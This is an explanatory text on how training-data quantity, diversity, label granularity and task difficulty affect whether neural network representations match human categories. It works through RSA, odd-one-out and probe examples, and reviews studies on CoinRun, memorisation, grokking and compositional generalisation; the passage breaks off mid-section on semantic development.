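# How data quantity and task difficulty decide whether learned concepts match human categories

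## Learned concepts, human categories and how a match is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program with many adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training on examples. Through training, the network learns to treat some inputs as alike and others as different, much as people group spaniels and mastiffs together as dogs. The network's groupings don't necessarily match human ones. Researchers in machine learning and cognitive science have developed ways to measure how closely they agree, and call the degree of agreement representational alignment. The term covers only how two systems arrange the same items, so a network can score well on it and still serve harmful purposes.

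How closely a network's learned concepts match human categories depends on the number and variety of training examples, how finely the labels divide them, the difficulty of the task, and the size of the network. Developers often use a limited number of human judgments, such as ratings or comparisons between two answers, to teach a system what people want. These judgments plausibly teach it more when the network already groups situations roughly as the judges do.

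### Representations, features and training

An image enters a network as a list of numbers giving the brightness and colour of its pixels. The network processes the list in layers, each made up of many units. Each unit combines the numbers from the layer before, according to its weights, into one new number, its activation. All the activations in a layer form the representation of the image at that layer. They fix a point in a space with one dimension per activation, just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, recorded 4,096 activations from the last hidden layer of each of two image classifiers, so each image became a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Distances and angles can be calculated in that space to find which images lie close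 together.

A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction in this space. If the step from hammer to dog points roughly the same way as the step from saw to cat, that shared direction encodes something like "animal", though many features have no everyday name. A point's position along a feature's direction indicates how strongly that feature is present.

In the simplest kind of training, every example comes with a label, the answer the network should give. ImageNet, the usual training set for the vision models in this literature, has 1.2 million photographs under 1,000 labels, 120 of which are dog breeds. A formula called the loss measures the network's error. For classification it is usually the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label. This is about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9,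 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The training procedure computes the loss on a small batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. No term in the loss depends on whether dogs lie nearer to cats than to hammers in the network's representations, so any such arrangement is a by-product of training.

### The categories people use

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, defined a category as a number of objects that people consider equivalent, and a taxonomy as a system of categories in which narrower ones sit inside wider ones. For example, kitchen chairs are chairs, and chairs are furniture. They argued that one level of a taxonomy, which they named the basic level, has a special standing. Categories wider than the basic level are superordinate, and narrower ones are subordinate. *Basic Category Usage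 in Vision Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a person who sees a picture of a dog and is more likely to say "dog" than "animal" or the name of the breed.

In their first experiment, Rosch and her colleagues asked 200 students to list the attributes of named objects, with 20 students for each name. An attribute counted if at least six of the 20 listed it, and seven judges then corrected the lists. Furniture as a whole had no shared attributes. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged 7.0 each, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chairs averaged 7.8, so almost all of the increase came at the basic level, the level of tables, lamps and chairs. Rosch and her colleagues explained this pattern through cue validity, the probability that an object belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute. Cue validity summed over a category's attributes is highest for basic-level categories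 such as chairs. It is lower for furniture, whose members share little, and for kitchen chairs, which share most of their attributes with other chairs.

The basic level depends on the person as well as on the objects. The experimenters had classed tree, fish and bird as superordinate categories, but their students treated them as basic ones. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts used subordinate names as often as basic ones within their own field, and applied them as quickly. A network that keeps 120 dog breeds far apart therefore differs from how most people categorize dogs, but perhaps less from how a breeder does.

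Category levels can also serve as training labels. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) had online workers sort the 1,860 nodes of the ImageNet hierarchy into the three levels, which yielded 308 basic-level categories. It then trained a network on those categories with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

Names divide items into categories with sharp boundaries, but most comparisons with networks use judgments of similarity, which is a matter of degree. Peterson and his co-authors had people rate the similarity of pairs of images from 0 to 10, collecting ten ratings for each of the 7,140 pairs in a set of 120 images. With rating scales, one person's 6 may be another's 8. The triplet odd-one-out task avoids this problem by having participants pick which of three items is least like the other two. An equivalent task asks which of two items is more like a third.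 In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) put that question to language models in words.

Treating similarity judgments as distances is an assumption. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) recounts that the psychologist Amos Tversky rejected it in 1977 because people's judgments are asymmetric (A can seem more like B than B like A) and shift with context. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances fit human judgments very well once each dimension has a weight that suits the context. In the triplet task, the third item provides some context. Given a dog, a cat and a hammer, people pair the dog with the cat, but if a wolf replaces the hammer, they may well pair the dog with the wolf.

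### Three measurements, worked on four pictures

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares two systems through their tables of dissimilarities. A network's units have no counterparts in a set of human ratings, and *Representational geometry* explains why the tables make counterparts unnecessary: both systems have an entry for "dog and cat", whatever their parts. Take an invented network with four units and these activations:

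| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Cat | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Hammer | −3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Saw | −1 | 3 | −3 | 1 |

The first step is to correlate each pair of rows. A common measure of dissimilarity is one minus the Pearson correlation, which Mehta and Bonner (2026) also use in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. It runs from 0 for rows with the same pattern to 2 for rows with opposite patterns. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the full table as a square with zeros on its diagonal, where each item is compared with itself. Each pair appears twice, so six numbers are enough here. The human column is also invented; its values could be ten minus an average similarity rating.

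| Pair | Correlation | Network dissimilarity | Rank | Human dissimilarity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hammer, saw | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog, saw | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Cat, saw | −0.6 | 1.6 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Dog, hammer | −0.8 | 1.8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Cat, hammer | −1.0 | 2.0 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

The last step is to correlate the two columns of dissimilarities. Mehta and Bonner use the Spearman correlation, which uses only ranks. The ranks differ by one in four rows and agree in the other two, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or about 0.89. A real network has many layers, each with its own table. Mehta and Bonner choose the best layer on one set of items and report its score on another, because choosing and scoring on the same items would inflate the score.

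**Odd-one-out accuracy** applies the human task directly to the representation. In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compute the cosine of the angle between each pair of representations in a triplet and take the item outside the highest-cosine pair as the odd one out. Each row in the example sums to zero, which makes the cosine equal to the correlation, so the table above already gives the cosines. They are 0.8 for dog and cat, −0.8 for dog and hammer, and −1.0 for cat and hammer, so the hammer is the odd one out. If the human participant also chose the hammer, the triplet counts as a match. Accuracy is the share of all triplets that match, and guessing would get one third of them right.

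**A linear probe** tests what one can read from a representation. The experimenter freezes the network and fits only a linear map to its activations. For a yes-or-no concept, this map is a weighted sum of the activations, compared with a threshold. In this example, the sum can be unit 1 minus unit 4, which is 6 for both animals, −6 for the hammer and −2 for the saw, so a threshold at zero divides animals from tools. Geometrically, the threshold is a flat boundary through the space. A concept's separability is how well the best such boundary divides the items.

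Muttenthaler and his co-authors use a richer probe, a matrix that stretches and rotates the whole space to fit human triplet choices. They turn the three similarities in each triplet into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the three exponentials. With the cosines above, the probability that dog and cat are the closest pair is e^0.8 / (e^0.8 + e^−0.8 + e^−1.0), or about 0.73. They fit the matrix to make the pairs people chose more probable, with a penalty on large entries, and test it on objects left out of the fit. Such a matrix may still fail on other categories. When Peterson and his colleagues reweighted features to match human ratings of fruit, the new weights did not work on animals.

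### The THINGS judgments and their ceiling

Most of the large comparisons between vision models and people use one collection, THINGS, which contains photographs of 1,854 object concepts, all picturable American English nouns. The concepts correspond to basic-level categories such as dog, car, spaghetti and foot, and fall under 27 broader categories, according to *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*. The first set of triplet judgments contained 1.46 million choices from 5,301 online workers. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) enlarged the set to 4.70 million choices from 12,340 participants.

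Even that is under half a percent of the 1.06 billion triplets possible with 1,854 objects. Hebart's group therefore fitted a model to the choices. It describes each object with 66 numbers, many of which stand for recognisable properties such as being a plant or being colourful. The human table in an RSA with THINGS usually comes from this model, so the table is itself an estimate. The model predicts about 64% of choices correctly.

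That score is better than it looks, because people often disagree. Cat, dog and candelabra is an easy triplet, but knife, table and candelabra is harder. If 15 of 25 people choose the knife, no fixed answer can agree with more than 15 of them. For the original set, the researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets and put the highest achievable accuracy at 67.22%, plus or minus about one percentage point. A model at 60% has covered about four fifths of the distance from chance to that ceiling. Hebart and colleagues later obtained estimates of this ceiling between 67.67% and 68.91%, depending on the sample.

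People who saw the same triplet twice gave the same answer 86.34% of the time. They saw only 16 to 20 other triplets in between, so memory may have helped, and Hebart and colleagues treat the figure as an upper bound. It still suggests that a good part of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. A model at the 67% ceiling would match the crowd's most common answer rather than any particular person's view.

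### Where the measures mislead

A concept can be perfectly readable and yet have almost no influence on the arrangement. Suppose the dog and the hammer were photographed on grass, the cat and the saw indoors, and a second invented network responds mainly to the background:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (grass) | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Hammer (grass) | 2 | 4 | −4 | −2 |
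| Cat (indoors) | −2 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Saw (indoors) | −4 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

A probe that adds units 1 and 3 and subtracts units 2 and 4 separates the animals from the tools perfectly, giving 4 for both animals and −4 for both tools. But the animal direction accounts for only a tenth of the variance (the total spread of the points), and the background accounts for the rest. In the triplet of dog, cat and hammer, dog and hammer are now the closest pair, so cat is the odd one out, and the RSA score against the same human table is exactly zero.

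Trained networks show the same thing. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network that learned to report two properties of its input, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard one that needs a highly nonlinear calculation. It reported both without error on new inputs, yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%. RSA rated this network as very similar to one that computed only the easy property and very different from one that computed only the hard property. An earlier related paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that RSA rated two networks that both computed whether a sum was odd or even as less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple linear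 features.

A low RSA score does not prove that a network lacks a concept, and a network may not use the information that a successful probe finds. Before calling a pattern a representation, Lampinen and colleagues also require that changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour in the expected way.

RSA has a further weakness when the items span many categories. In a set of ten categories with ten items each, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs fall inside a category, so the score depends mostly on how the categories lie relative to one another. A network can score well above zero from a broad division alone. In the four-picture example, a network that puts the two within-group pairs first and orders everything else at random scores 0.69 on average, and it still scores 0.37 with everything else in exactly the wrong order. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025)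 gives the example of a model that keeps animals apart from vehicles but loses the finer distinctions that people make within each. The paper instead drops the assumption that the model's representation of a dog corresponds to the human one, and tests whether a matching procedure can recover that correspondence from the two arrangements alone.

In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) passed the same points, standing for birds and bicycles, through two very different mathematical functions and obtained highly correlated similarity tables. With points standing for dogs and aeroplanes, the same functions gave a low correlation. They argue that the nested categories in common test sets make misleadingly high scores likely in practice. This is evidence against inferring a shared mechanism from a shared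 arrangement, but it is less of a problem for the narrower question of whether the arrangements agree. Even on that question, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) notes that its correlation of 0.55 between people and an image classifier does not by itself show which properties produce the agreement.

Odd-one-out accuracy also favours broad distinctions when the triplets are random. With ten categories of ten items each, fewer than one triplet in a hundred falls entirely inside a single category. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected separate triplets for three kinds of distinction. Agreement among people was 61.92% for broad distinctions, 65.92% for fine ones within a category and 89.21% for the boundaries between categories, so the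 ceiling on accuracy depends on the kind of triplet.

### Quantity, diversity, steps, granularity and difficulty

"More data" and "a harder task" each cover several changes at once. More data can mean more examples, more diverse examples or more training steps. Diversity is the number of different situations among the examples, so ten thousand frames from one film of one street have little diversity. Training steps are updates to the network's weights, and a network usually passes over the same examples many times. With 1.2 million images in batches of 256, one pass takes about 4,700 steps. With 1% of the images, it takes about 47. An experimenter who cuts the data to 1% but keeps the same number of passes therefore also cuts the number of training steps a hundredfold.

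Label granularity is how finely the labels divide the examples. A label from 1,000 equally common classes carries about 10 bits of information, and one from eight carries 3. Granularity can change while the images stay the same, but the number of images per class changes too. Grouping ImageNet's 1,000 classes into eight raises it from 1,200 to 150,000. Mehta and Bonner separate granularity from quantity with two comparisons. In the first, they sort the same photographs into 2 to 64 classes and compare the results with those from the original 1,000. In the second, they train on about 1% of the photographs, with either coarse or fine labels. Coarse labels give the closer match to human similarity judgments in both comparisons.

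Difficulty here means how strongly a task limits the set of networks that can solve it. Having more classes does not necessarily tighten that limit. If every photograph carried a coloured tag that gave away its label, a network could tell a thousand classes apart without any concept of a dog. Conversely, the easy and hard properties in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues both had two classes and used the same inputs, so they did not differ in data quantity or granularity. Adding a second task can only shrink the set of networks that solve both, or leave it unchanged. A complicated calculation, however, can still allow several solutions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that a network can compute "one or the other but not both" in several ways, each with its own arrangement of the same four inputs.

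## How many different examples a network needs before it learns general features

A network can get every training example right by memorizing each one with its answer, or by learning features that many examples share and working out the answers from those. Only the shared features help with examples it has never seen. Memorizing takes little capacity when there are few different examples, but each new example adds to what the network must store, while a feature such as "has four legs" can be reused for new dogs.

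### Room to memorise

Networks can have more than enough weights to memorize their training labels. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the models retained at most about 3.6 bits per weight (*How much do language models memorize?*). At that rate, about 3.3 million weights could hold all 1.2 million ImageNet labels at 10 bits each, and ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million. The 1% of ImageNet that Mehta and Bonner used would need about 33,000 weights. These are rough estimates, since image classifiers may store labels less efficiently than language models store strings.

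On real text, the models memorised until they reached this capacity limit. With larger training sets, they stored less about individual passages and more about patterns that recur across passages. However, capacity is only the maximum a network can store, and a network may learn general features long before it reaches that maximum.

### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies, saws and lava to reach a coin. A program generates each level's layout at random, so an experimenter can choose how many different levels an agent (a network that selects actions) trains on. In 2020, researchers used the game to study when an agent's features become interpretable, meaning that a person can recognise what they stand for.

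The researchers trained their main agent for about two billion time steps, after which it failed only about one level in 200. From each picture of the game, the agent computed its next action and an estimate of its chance of success. The researchers calculated how much each activation in one middle layer of the network raised or lowered this estimate. They then compressed these contributions into a few directions, many of which matched things a player would name, such as coins, saws and enemies moving left.

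To check that the agent used these features, the researchers edited its weights to remove the saw direction. The share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other causes barely changed. Lampinen and colleagues ask for this kind of causal evidence before calling a pattern a representation. However, when the researchers made the saws invisible, the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to them, so it must also have had other ways of detecting saws.

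The researchers then trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each number of levels. Two of the researchers independently rated eight features of every agent, without being told how many levels it had trained on. They judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the two agents' average success rate and the average of the four ratings.

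| Training levels | Success on unseen levels | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so training performance did not reveal these differences. The agents trained on 100 levels seem to have memorised them. In the one agent that the researchers examined closely, the estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, as if the agent were tracking how much time was left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. With so few levels, a background object can be enough to identify the level and how far the agent has got through it.

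The ratings did not rise in step with success on unseen levels. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success improved by 11 percentage points and the ratings did not improve. The ratings rose fastest between 3,000 and 10,000 levels, when the agents could already complete nine in ten new levels. The dip after 100 levels is weak evidence of a real decline, because a single rating of 52.5% pulls up the average at 100 levels and the other three average 9%. The raters also disagreed about the same agents, giving one trained on 10,000 levels ratings of 90% and 56%.

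The researchers ran this comparison to test what they called the diversity hypothesis. They had found interpretable features only after training on many different levels, and they suspected that such features usually form at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training situations vary enough at that level. The reasoning for "only if" is that a feature must be general for a person to recognise it, and training on few situations does not favour general features over memorised ones. The "if" half is weaker, because even very diverse data will not produce a feature that is of no use for the task. They expected this half to hold very often in practice, but not always.

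The words "level of abstraction" matter because CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but draws the objects from a small stock of pictures. The readable features were at the level of objects, while the features of smaller visual details seemed to be mostly memorised arrangements of colours. The coin was always at the end of each game level, and agents trained this way have learned to run to the end rather than to the coin.

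The researchers had doubts about their own ratings. A rater could sometimes guess from the smoothness of an agent's estimates that it had trained on few levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which biases the results towards that trend. They called the results mainly illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that adding diversity is not always enough. They varied the visual details by generating new pictures for the objects and adding noise to the images, and they briefly tried adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. They then searched for the image that most strongly activated a chosen part of the network, a standard technique that produces recognisable patterns on a good image classifier. On the CoinRun agents it produced featureless clouds of colour, and the added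 diversity made no noticeable difference. The researchers thought this was because CoinRun requires little visual skill, so an agent can still identify an object from a few telltale pixels. If so, extra variety helps only when it makes such shortcuts fail.

### Stored examples and stored features

When a network learns to play a game, it is hard to tell from its weights whether it has memorised a level or learned a general feature. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built a network so small that they could see the difference. Each input was a list of 10,000 numbers, one for each feature. Each number was zero 99.9% of the time, so a typical input had about ten active features. The network had to compress each input into two numbers and then reconstruct the original from them. With only two numbers per input,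 the researchers could plot everything the network stored.

With a small training set, each example lay at its own corner of a regular polygon, and the 10,000 features formed a shapeless scatter. The network represented each example as if it were a feature. With a large training set, five of the true features formed a pentagon, and the network mostly did not represent the rest. At sizes in between, the error on new inputs rose and then fell. This pattern, known as double descent, here marked the change from storing examples to storing features.

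Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the experiment to find out what determines when a network switches from memorising examples to learning features. The switch depended on how often features occurred, but not on the penalty on large weights. Networks learned features once each one had appeared about ten times in the training set, which takes about 10,000 inputs for a feature present in one input out of 1,000. This rule was less accurate for networks with more than two hidden units. Jermyn also tested duplicates. When one example occurred five times among 30,000, the network used one of the five corners for that example instead of a general feature. Adding copies of an example therefore made memorisation more likely.

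A preliminary follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* changed part of this account. When the team tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training update), storing examples gave the lowest training error for training sets of up to about 500,000 examples, by which point each feature has appeared about 500 times. As the training set grew from 1,000 examples towards that size, the best networks gradually went from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with shared features. The earlier networks had learned features from far fewer examples because training had failed to find the better memorising solution. The team blamed the unusually small hidden layer and expected such failures to be much rarer in realistic networks. A count like "ten appearances" depends on how the network is trained as well as on the data.

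The same contrast appears in networks that generate images. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a small version with one hidden layer. They proved that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images differ enough from one another, one solution stores a single image in the weights of each unit it uses. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights. After training on 10,000, the weights captured general statistics of faces.

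The two solutions also produce different patterns of activity in the network. A memorised picture strongly activates a few units, while a newly generated one spreads its activity over many. Zhang and colleagues found the same difference in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and used it to detect memorised pictures. They also describe a mixed regime, in which one network memorises the rare kinds of picture in its training set and generalises over the common kinds. A large training set therefore does not guarantee that a network learns general features for every kind of picture in it.

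### The critical size of a training set

For some tasks, we can calculate how much data is needed to determine the right representation. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Understanding Grokking* for a network that adds two whole numbers. The network has an adjustable vector (a list of values) for each number, such as v5 for the number 5. To add 5 and 9, it computes v5 + v9 and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that gives the answer. The vectors start out random, so they don't reflect the order of the numbers.

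Suppose the training set includes 5 + 7 and 6 + 6. The decoder has to answer 12 to both. If it never gives the same answer to two different inputs, then v5 + v7 must equal v6 + v6, so the step from v5 to v6 is the same as the step from v6 to v7. Likewise, 6 + 8 and 7 + 7 make the step from v7 to v8 equal to the step before it, and 7 + 9 and 8 + 8 do the same for the step from v8 to v9. All four steps are therefore equal, so v5 + v9 = v6 + v8. The network has learned to answer 14 to 6 + 8, so it will also answer 14 to 5 + 9, which it has never seen.

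Every two training examples with the same answer give an equation like these. If there are too few equations, many arrangements of the vectors fit the training set, and most give wrong answers to new sums. With enough equations, the vectors must be evenly spaced along a line. The numbers 0 to 9 give 55 different sums, counting 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 as one. Liu and colleagues calculated that the chance of a training set forcing the vectors into a line rises sharply when the set contains about 40% of these sums, or 22. The networks they trained also showed a change at about the same fraction, and above it they needed fewer training steps as the data increased.

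The threshold depends on how the examples relate to one another. The only way to get 0 is 0 + 0, so that example supplies no equation relating the vectors, however many times it appears in training. A training set in which no two different sums had the same answer would leave the vectors undetermined.

The theory leaves out how the decoder learns, and its predictions of training time match the real networks only roughly. A decoder that gives one answer to a whole region of inputs could also succeed without exact equations. Even with enough data, the outcome depends on the training settings. With some settings, the networks generalised at once. With others, they memorised the training set first and generalised much later, which is called grokking. With still others, they only memorised, or failed to learn even the training examples.

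*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports results for modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Networks trained on 1,000 or 1,500 examples got fewer than half of the new examples right. At the critical data size, networks memorised the training set within 500 steps but took about 3,500 to generalise. With more data, they generalised in about 500 steps.

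*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) accounts for such a threshold by comparing the weights needed to memorise examples with those needed for a general solution. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that gets the same result with smaller weights. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, but a general solution can handle more examples without them. At the critical dataset size, both solutions are equally favoured, and beyond it weight decay favours the general one.

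Network size also affects this competition. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small networks of many sizes on the division version of the clock task. They measured how long each network took to generalise and how long it took to memorise an equal amount of random labels. Memorisation time depended mainly on how much of the network's capacity the labels would fill. Their fitted formula gives a memorisation time of about 37 passes through the data if the labels would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 if they would fill half.

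Some networks with plenty of room for the whole training set generalised without memorising first, because general features were quicker to learn. Larger networks memorise faster, and beyond a certain size they consistently memorised first and generalised later. Song and Ye's two measurements tracked that size across datasets, although the predictions were off by a systematic amount. On their largest datasets, no network size they tried memorised first in all ten runs.

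### More images or more combinations

Pictures, unlike sums, combine many properties at once. A collection may hold a million photographs of red apples and yellow bananas without a single yellow apple. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) asked whether adding images or adding combinations does more to improve compositional generalisation, the ability to deal with new combinations of familiar properties.

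Each dataset had two labelled properties, such as colour and shape, each with n possible values, giving n × n combinations. Each value appeared in k combinations during training, and the test used the remaining combinations. With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, the network trained on eight combinations and was tested on the other eight. Position, rotation and other unlabelled properties also varied, so one combination could appear in many different images.

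Uselis and his co-authors trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on five datasets of simple shapes, coloured digits and rendered scenes. They chose conditions that favoured success, including using the test results to pick the best point in each training run. With three values per property and two combinations per value, the networks were almost perfect on combinations they had seen, but their accuracy in recognising digits dropped by about 78% on new ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one property dropped by only 3% to 17%.

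To test the effect of quantity, one experiment used three values per property, with each value appearing in only one combination, and increased the number of images fourfold. For coloured digits, this meant going from 7,500 to 30,000 images. Accuracy on new combinations stayed 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. This is an extreme test, because if each colour occurs with only one digit, colour alone predicts both labels perfectly, and no number of such images can show which property a label refers to. The experiment shows that more images cannot make up for combinations that are missing altogether, but it is weaker evidence about the value of more images when the combinations already overlap.

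Accuracy on new combinations went up when the training images covered more values of each property, even with the total number of images held fixed. It also went up when the images covered more combinations of the same values.

The representations changed along with the accuracy. When the networks had seen at most 10% of the combinations, a linear probe trained on every combination recovered the properties less than 80% of the time, and accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance. Between 25% and 75%, the probe recovered the properties perfectly, and the networks got 60% to 80% of new combinations right. Above 75%, accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets and the representations became strongly linear.

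Linear here means that the representation of a red square is close to the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "square". Uselis and colleagues measured this by R², the share of the variation in the representations that such sums reproduce. R² exceeded 0.8 at the highest diversity. The colour and shape vectors were also nearly at right angles, so changing the colour hardly affected the part that encodes shape. A probe could be perfect even when the representations were not linear, because linear structure needed many more combinations.

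Once a network represents concepts linearly, a classifier trained on its representations needs fewer examples. If the network represents color and shape linearly, for example, its representation of a blue square equals that of a red square, minus that of a red circle, plus that of a blue circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that when representations are perfectly linear and their vectors are independent enough of one another, a simple classifier needs only two combinations per value, such as red, to get all the others right. In their experiments, though, networks acquired such representations only after seeing most of the combinations.

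Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested the less extreme cases. They rendered scenes of several objects and trained networks to answer questions about them from the representations of existing vision models. Each full training set had 40,000 images. In two of their three simulated worlds, the training objects came from 80%, 40% or 20% of the possible combinations of properties, and the test objects came from a held-out 20%. In one of these worlds, with the vision model DINOv2 and the larger of two question-answering networks, accuracy on the test objects fell from 85.4% to 70.3% to 55.4% as the training set covered fewer combinations. Accuracy on familiar combinations rose, since there was less to learn.

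They also varied the number of images. With about 16,000 images from the most diverse set, nearly every network was at least as accurate as it had been with all 40,000 from the medium-diversity set. Quantity still mattered. In one world, diversity made little difference until the networks had about 8,000 images, and doubling the number after that helped most when diversity was high. When the images covered few combinations, adding more sometimes failed to improve accuracy or even reduced it.

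Limited training diversity caused failures even when a network didn't have to identify objects from images. Kapl and colleagues gave one network the true properties of every object, and its accuracy on new combinations still fell from almost 100% with the most diverse training set to below 80% with the least diverse. Representations that gave each object its own vector usually did better than others when images, combinations or computing power were limited.

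*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar comparison on artificial data. Increasing a measure of diversity from 0.1 to 0.6 raised the accuracy of selecting the right features from 20% to 100%. Using ten times as many samples raised it from 70% to 100%. Each factor therefore limited accuracy in some conditions. The larger gain from diversity does not establish that it is the stronger influence, because that gain started from a much lower accuracy.

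Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that ordinary networks handle new combinations once the data and the network are large enough. By more data they meant more distinct tasks, each combining a few modules from a common stock, so their result may not conflict with that of Uselis and colleagues, although it seems to. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Having many tasks was not enough if a module was missing from all of them or if one group of modules never appeared with the rest. Given enough different tasks, larger networks did better, even though they had more room to memorise. In the networks that generalised, a linear probe could recover which modules made up a task.

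Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) have since proved a result in the opposite direction in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They considered properties with two values and a linear classifier trained on a fixed representation. If the classifier gets every combination right, and gives the same probabilities whichever suitable subset of combinations it learned from, then the representation must be a sum of one vector per property, with the differences between values at right angles across properties. Existing vision models only partly fit this structure, with an R² mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Models with higher scores were more accurate on new combinations.

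### Diversity in language and across vision models

*Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) trained small language models on 100 artificial facts, each a pair of symbols that belong together, and varied how many of ten kinds of surrounding sequence, or context, each fact appeared in. All the models learned to recall the facts in contexts they had seen. When each fact appeared in very few kinds of context, some models failed in new ones, and for certain kinds of context further training never helped. Showing each fact in many kinds of context slowed learning at first but led to better recall in the end, so a medium number was best when training was short.

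Behnia and colleagues traced the failures to particular parts of the models. They took the layers that turn symbols into vectors, and vectors back into symbols, from a model trained on diverse data and put them into a new model. The rest of the new model then learned to generalise even from the low-diversity data. A representation learned from diverse data can make up for a lack of diversity in later training, at least in models this small.

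The CoinRun researchers asked people to rate features, but the researchers in these experiments did not, and general features need not be the ones people use. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measured how much the dimensions of one vision model's representations also occur in other models. Four networks of the same design scored 0.056 after training on faces alone, 0.086 on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 on two broad collections of photographs. The face collection had more than twice as many images as ImageNet, the broad collection with the highest score, so the number of images cannot explain the face-trained network's low score. The collections differed in more than diversity, and the researchers did not claim that diversity caused the difference in scores. The score also compares models only with one another, and they could share a dimension that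 plays no part in how people group objects.

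## Which categories are learned first as examples accumulate

Networks tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones, such as animals versus plants before birds versus fish. Infants and young children generally do the same. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explained this order with a network simple enough to solve exactly.

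### A table of facts as a sum of modes

The network receives an item, such as a canary, and has to output its properties. It has one hidden layer and it is linear, meaning that each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Here is a small set of facts for it to learn:

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
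| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of simpler tables called modes. In a table of items and their properties, each mode links a pattern across the items, such as the difference between animals and plants, to the properties that follow that pattern. The mode's singular value measures how strong the pattern is.

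We can find this table's singular values by counting shared properties. Each item has three properties and shares two with its partner and one with each item in the other pair. To get the singular value of the animal-plant mode, we add the counts within a pair, subtract the counts across pairs, and take the square root.

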